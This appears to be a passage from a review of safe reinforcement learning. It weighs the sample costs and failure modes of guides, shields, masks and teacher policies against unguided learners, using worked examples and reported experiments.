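ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL all learn a model of their environment. With or without a guide, a model saves samples because the agent can practise on simulated steps instead of taking every step in the real environment. This sample efficiency is partly why As and colleagues chose the approach. If a safe agent with a model learns faster than an agent without one, as in a comparison between ActSafe and the constrained learner CPO, the model could explain the whole difference.

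Most of the experiments above avoid this problem. SOOPER and its baselines all used the same model-based design, so the use of a model can't explain why SOOPER did better. ActSafe's greedy baseline and the less cautious version of SBSRL also used models.

Model-based learners that had no help with safety are harder to find. OPAX is one, but it seeks information instead of reward, so it isn't a typical unguided learner. Vignola and colleagues also ran MBPO, a standard model-based algorithm without added pessimism, 25 times per task, and it exceeded the cost budget on some tasks. They report that SBSRL earned more reward than the safe baselines, which leaves open whether it also earned more than MBPO on the tasks where MBPO exceeded the budget.

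MBPO also began with a policy and cost estimates from the same recorded data as SBSRL, so the comparison doesn't show how many samples MBPO would need from scratch, or whether a safe agent could match it without recorded data. The 25 runs came from only five starting points, so they are less independent than 25 runs with separate seeds.

### Policies the agent can't reach safely

Some of the loss remains however well the agent chooses among safe policies. Vignola and colleagues prove that SBSRL ends with a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach from its starting policies through a continuous series of safe ones. Safe policies may form separate regions with unsafe policies between them, so SBSRL could miss a better policy in another region.

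Suppose a car can safely pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and the right is much faster. The car's initial policy passes on the left. If the policy changes gradually, some intermediate versions will drive straight into the obstacle. A safe agent won't try these versions if it can't rule out a collision, so it may never learn that the right side is better. An agent that is allowed to crash a few times can learn this quickly.

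A more accurate model can sometimes solve this problem. SBSRL keeps a margin below the budget to allow for errors in its models. When those errors are smaller, the margin can be smaller too, so more policies count as safe and two separate regions may join. If the policies between them are actually unsafe, the agent needs prior knowledge that the right side is safe.

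## What a guide costs, and what a flawed guide does

A cautious agent may be unable to learn some things on its own, such as which side of an obstacle is safe to pass, in which case someone has to supply the information. Comparisons of guided and unguided agents often leave out the effort this takes, and the information may also be wrong.

### How many tasks it takes to pay for a guide

Yang and colleagues don't count the samples used to train their guide. They argue that one guide can help with many tasks, so the number of these samples per task becomes negligible as the number of tasks grows.

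If a guide takes *G* samples to train and saves *s* samples on each task, the total saving after *n* tasks is *ns* − *G*, which is positive only when *n* is greater than *G*/*s*. If *G* is 1,000,000 and *s* is 200,000, the guide breaks even after five tasks and gives a net saving from the sixth. For a single task, using the guide takes 800,000 more samples than learning without it. The training samples become negligible only after many more tasks. Averaged over 50 tasks, they come to 20,000 per task, a tenth of the saving.

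Reuse on that scale is plausible for a guide like SaGui's, which never learns a particular goal and so can serve tasks with different rewards. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) give some evidence that safety knowledge carries over to new tasks. They trained an estimate of danger on one set of tasks and used it to restrict agents' actions while they learned new ones. In simulated navigation, four-legged walking and object handling with a robot hand, these agents learned faster and had far fewer accidents than agents trained by standard methods. A break-even calculation would still have to include the samples from the original tasks.

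The saving *s* must also persist from task to task. Yang and colleagues warn that their guide may not improve safety if the environment's costs or behaviour change. The more tasks a guide needs to break even, the more likely one of them differs in this way.

However, the calculation gives all samples equal weight, which understates the benefit of a guide that learns in a simulator. If a simulated step counts as a hundredth of a step on the real robot, a million simulated steps count as 10,000 real ones, and the guide in the example saves enough steps on the first task to make up for its training. A guide can therefore reduce the number of samples needed on the real robot while increasing the total.

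### Other costs

Some guides take up a person's time. The human supervisor in the driving trial had to watch the car for all 50 minutes of training. That supervision would be worthwhile on a real road because it saved hours of driving, but perhaps not in a simulator that can run unattended overnight. Hand-written rules need no samples, but an engineer has to write them. Even the computed mask for the water tank required somebody to write down the safety rule and how the valve behaves.

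The break-even formula also applies to accidents. The surgical robot's recovery policy learned from 649 violations that the researchers collected beforehand. Unless those violations were harmless, the policy reduces the total number of violations only if it later prevents more than 649. *Learning to be Safe* and SaGui both rely on a setting where the guide can learn from harmless accidents.

Without such a place, the agent has to make its mistakes in the real task. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) presents a shield that checks actions against a learned model of the environment. The agent must still visit unsafe states to learn what "unsafe" means. In one of the paper's tests, agents with a schedule for introducing the shield earned more reward over their first 100 episodes than agents without one. A shield trained on little data may well block the wrong actions.

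### Paying for preparation out of the same budget

A comparison on a single task is fair if both agents get the same total number of samples, including those the prepared agent uses in preparation. Tomilin and colleagues compared agents this way on the hardest level of four CRAX tasks. The two kinds of preparation they tried both show whether earlier training is worth the samples it uses, though neither is a guide in the strict sense, because no outside source of safety knowledge chooses actions.

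In curriculum learning, the agent trained on the easy, medium and hard versions of a task in turn, using a third of its samples on each. In the transfer test, an unconstrained learner trained on the hard version for half of the samples, and a constrained method then continued training its policy for the other half. The baselines were constrained methods that trained on the hard version throughout.

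| Task | Curriculum | Transfer from an unconstrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal: drive to goals among hazards | No gain | No gain |
| Reacher Reach: move a two-jointed arm to a target among hazards | Better for all methods but one | All methods but FOCOPS over the cost budget |
| Walker Pathway: walk along a path with hazard zones | Better | Better |
| Humanoid Height: move forward under a low ceiling | Better | No gain |

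In three of four cases, the curriculum therefore helped enough within a single task to make up for the samples it used on easier versions, which were two-thirds of its total. Tomilin and colleagues explain that agents that start on the hardest level often struggle because they mostly commit violations and make little progress.

The transfer test reverses the idea behind SaGui, since the starting policy has practised the task but ignores the danger. On Reacher Reach, Tomilin and colleagues suggest that such policies are hard to make safe afterwards. On Walker Pathway, ordinary constrained agents were too cautious and left much of their cost budget unused, while agents that started from an unconstrained policy used it better. But the unconstrained first half of a transfer run probably includes many violations, since the unconstrained learner in the main CRAX experiments ended over the budget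 on all eight tasks at the hardest level.

### A shortcut that the mask forbids

Now suppose somebody lays a plank beside the walkway. It starts to the left of the third cell and leads to the goal, so the agent can finish in four moves (forward, forward, left, forward) instead of ten. The plank is safe, but stepping off either side of it is fatal. The old mask still forbids every sideways step.

As before, a fall ends the episode, and the agent picks at random among its permitted actions until it finds a suitable route. Afterwards it can repeat the route without the waits. The table gives the average number of steps and counts falls until the agent finds the plank route, if it ever does.

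| Mask | Route of at most ten moves | Route of at most six moves | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 166 steps | 166 steps | 80 |
| Forbids every sideways step | 20 | Never | 0 |
| Forbids only the fatal steps | 13.5 | 27 | 0 |
| Same, but also permits the fatal step right from the third cell | 16 | 32 | 1 |

The agent with the old mask learns about eight times as fast as the agent without one under a ten-move standard, but it never succeeds under a six-move standard. The unmasked agent meets the six-move standard after 166 steps and 80 falls. It needs the same number of steps for both standards because 729 of its 730 first successes use the plank.

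The loss comes from the mask's mistake about the plank, since an accurate mask beats no mask by either standard. A mask with the opposite mistake, which permits one fatal step, adds only five steps on average but also causes an average of one fall. It needs far fewer samples than the over-cautious mask, but a designer who can't accept any falls would have to reject it.

### Teachers with bad habits

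A guide can also block a good action because the guide would have done something else. EGPO's expert takes over whenever it would have been unlikely to choose the learner's action, which works well if the expert is good. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a car stuck behind a slow vehicle. The learner tries to overtake, but its teacher prefers to stay behind and takes over each time, so the car never gets past.

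Their method, TS2C, compares expected returns instead of actions. The teacher takes over only if

$$V_{\text{teacher}}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{student}}}\left[Q_{\text{teacher}}(s,a)\right] > \varepsilon$$

*V* is the expected return if the teacher drives from state *s* onwards. *Q* is the expected return if the student chooses the next action *a* and the teacher drives after that. Suppose staying behind is worth 50 and the student's move to overtake is worth 55. Then *V* − *Q* is −5, so the student keeps control. If the student's action is worth 45 instead, *V* − *Q* is 5, which is above the threshold of 1.2 that Xue and colleagues used, so the teacher takes over. Ten neural networks estimate *Q*, and the teacher also takes over when their estimates differ too much, which suggests that the situation is unfamiliar.

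Xue and colleagues tested this in MetaDrive, the driving simulator from the EGPO experiments, with four seeds. Their teachers were policies saved at different stages of training, with high, medium and low performance. TS2C learners converged within 200,000 steps with every teacher. EGPO learners did much worse with the medium and low teachers, because the teachers' own performance limited them. With the medium teacher, TS2C learners also got more reward and had fewer training accidents than SAC and PPO learners with no teacher.

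The clearest evidence about the cause comes from an experiment in which Xue and colleagues changed only TS2C's takeover rule. TS2C performed poorly with a rule based on comparing actions. Their theorem limiting how far an agent under such a rule can outperform its teacher is weak support. The limit contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for their discount factor of 0.99, whereas no policy can earn more than 100 times the largest reward. The theorem therefore rules something out only if the teacher is in control almost all the time or the agent's and teacher's policies are nearly the same.

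How much an imperfect teacher hurts depends on the task. EGPO was the best method on a pendulum task, where the agent controls only one number and the ideal action is never far from the teacher's. It struggled with two simulated walking and hopping robots. It also did very badly at driving when the teacher had learned with SAC. The SAC teacher's actions varied less than a PPO teacher's, so it treated more of the learner's actions as wrong and intervened more often.

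TS2C allows the learner more freedom, but it needs more data. The teacher first drives for 50,000 steps to provide data for the value estimates. That is a quarter of the steps the learner needs to converge, and it excludes the samples used to train the teacher. The method also requires access to the task's reward. Xue and colleagues' limit on training accidents loosens as the learner's return rises above the teacher's, so it gives a weaker safety guarantee for a learner that far outperforms its teacher.

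### Loosening an over-cautious shield

A shield can be too restrictive even if its model of the environment is exact. In Pranger and Könighofer's lava world, the risk threshold determines how far the agent must stay from the lava, so a stricter threshold could block a short route that the designer would have accepted.

Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that an agent that trains and operates behind a sufficiently permissive safety filter can eventually earn as much reward as the best safe policy. In their tests on Safety Gymnasium, filtered agents had no violations in training and finished at least as well as unfiltered ones. They recommend using the most permissive safety filter available. A mask that forbids the plank doesn't meet the theorem's condition. The theorem also doesn't establish how many samples the agent needs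 to reach the best safe policy's performance.

The most permissive shield is hard to build when the designer accepts a small risk. Suppose an agent may have at most a 5% chance of falling in an episode, and its route has two optional bridges, each with a 3% chance of a fall. Crossing either one is acceptable, but crossing both carries a 5.9% risk. A cautious shield forbids both bridges. A shield that tracks the agent's earlier choices can permit the second bridge if the agent skipped the first.

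*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) calls a safe shield "saturated" if it can't permit anything more without losing its guarantee. In its experiments, pessimistic shields permitted the same actions as classical ones, while optimistic shields blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. Saturated shields permit more than pessimistic ones and are just as safe. Their main drawback is that they may have to store many combinations of past events and actions, so the extra freedom requires more memory and computation, not more samples.

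The problem is different if the shield's model comes from the agent's own data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield as new data arrive, and has to deal with exploration beyond the actions the shield allows. An agent that is never allowed to step sideways collects no data about the plank, so its shield keeps blocking that step. If the agent sometimes ignores the shield, it may find the plank, but it may also fall. The paper acknowledges this trade-off between safety and exploration.

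Carr and colleagues suggest removing an over-conservative shield after initial training, if the states it forbids are unfortunate but not critical to safety. On the walkway, this would let the agent discover the plank after it had learned the longer route. Removing the shield isn't an option where a single fall is unacceptable.

### When the real robot is heavier than the simulated one

SaGui's safety proof assumes that hazards behave the same way in the simulator and in the real task. Zubia, Simão and Jansen tested what happens when this assumption is false in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025). They trained guides in three simulated navigation tasks, then varied the robot's mass and friction from 0.5 to 1.5 times their original values, in 64 combinations.

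To prepare guides for such changes, they disturbed the guides' actions during training. One method mixed random noise into each action. These are some of the resulting costs, with the budget for each task in the first row:

| Weight of noise in training | Easiest task, worst case | Easiest task, average | Middle task, average | Hardest task, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Budget* | *5* | *5* | *8* | *25* |
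| 0 | 805 | 317 | 269 | 89 |
| 0.12 | 874 | 438 | 179 | 34 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 22 | 127 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 18 | 168 |
| 0.35 | 135 | 12 | 59 | 190 |

The guide trained without noise far exceeded the budget on average in all three tasks. In the easiest task, two of the noise-trained guides stayed within the budget even in the worst combination. In the other two tasks, every noise-trained guide exceeded the budget on average. Zubia and colleagues warn against reading a trend into the amount of noise, because they trained only one batch of guides.

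They also trained students in the middle task with a robot that was 50% heavier than the original and had half the friction. One student had the guide with a noise weight of 0.29, and another had a guide trained by Yang and colleagues' method. The student with the noise-trained guide was safe almost from the first episode and started with a much higher return. This is a large benefit from a small change in how the guide trains, but the comparison used only one guide of each kind.

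A guide can be safe without being a good teacher, as is true of one that stands still. In the easiest task, the guide with a noise weight of 0.29 had a worst-case cost of only 3.2, but the student it guided under unfavourable conditions was exceptionally unsafe early on.

Under their theorem, a guide is safe in the real task if it is safe in every simulated environment within some distance of the original. In practice, nobody knows that distance in advance, and if it is very large, there may be no policy that is both safe and useful. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar dilemma in moving policies from simulators to real robots. Provably robust methods are hard to apply to large problems, while training in many randomly altered simulators is more practical but prone to unsafe behaviour. Its method adds pessimism to the random alterations.

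### Learning to manage without the guide

An agent can become dependent on its guide even if the guide makes no mistakes. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) considers this a problem only if the agent later has to act without the guide. In that case, the relevant measure is how many samples the agent needs before it can act safely without it.

By that measure, guidance can slow learning. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports an experiment in which agents learned a game between two competing snakes, with a reward that encouraged them to cut off their opponent. Some agents trained with a shield and one trained without. The researchers regularly tested every agent's policy in 1,000 games with no shield. After 270,000 training episodes, the agent trained without a shield outperformed all the others in these tests and had learned more about avoiding violations.

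A penalty of 100 for every blocked action didn't close the gap. The paper suggests this is because the shield penalises actions that could lead to a violation later, whereas the unshielded agent is penalised for the action that directly causes one. For a designer who wants a snake that can play without a shield, the saving *s* in this game is negative, so reusing the shield would never make up for the work of building it, however many games it was used for.
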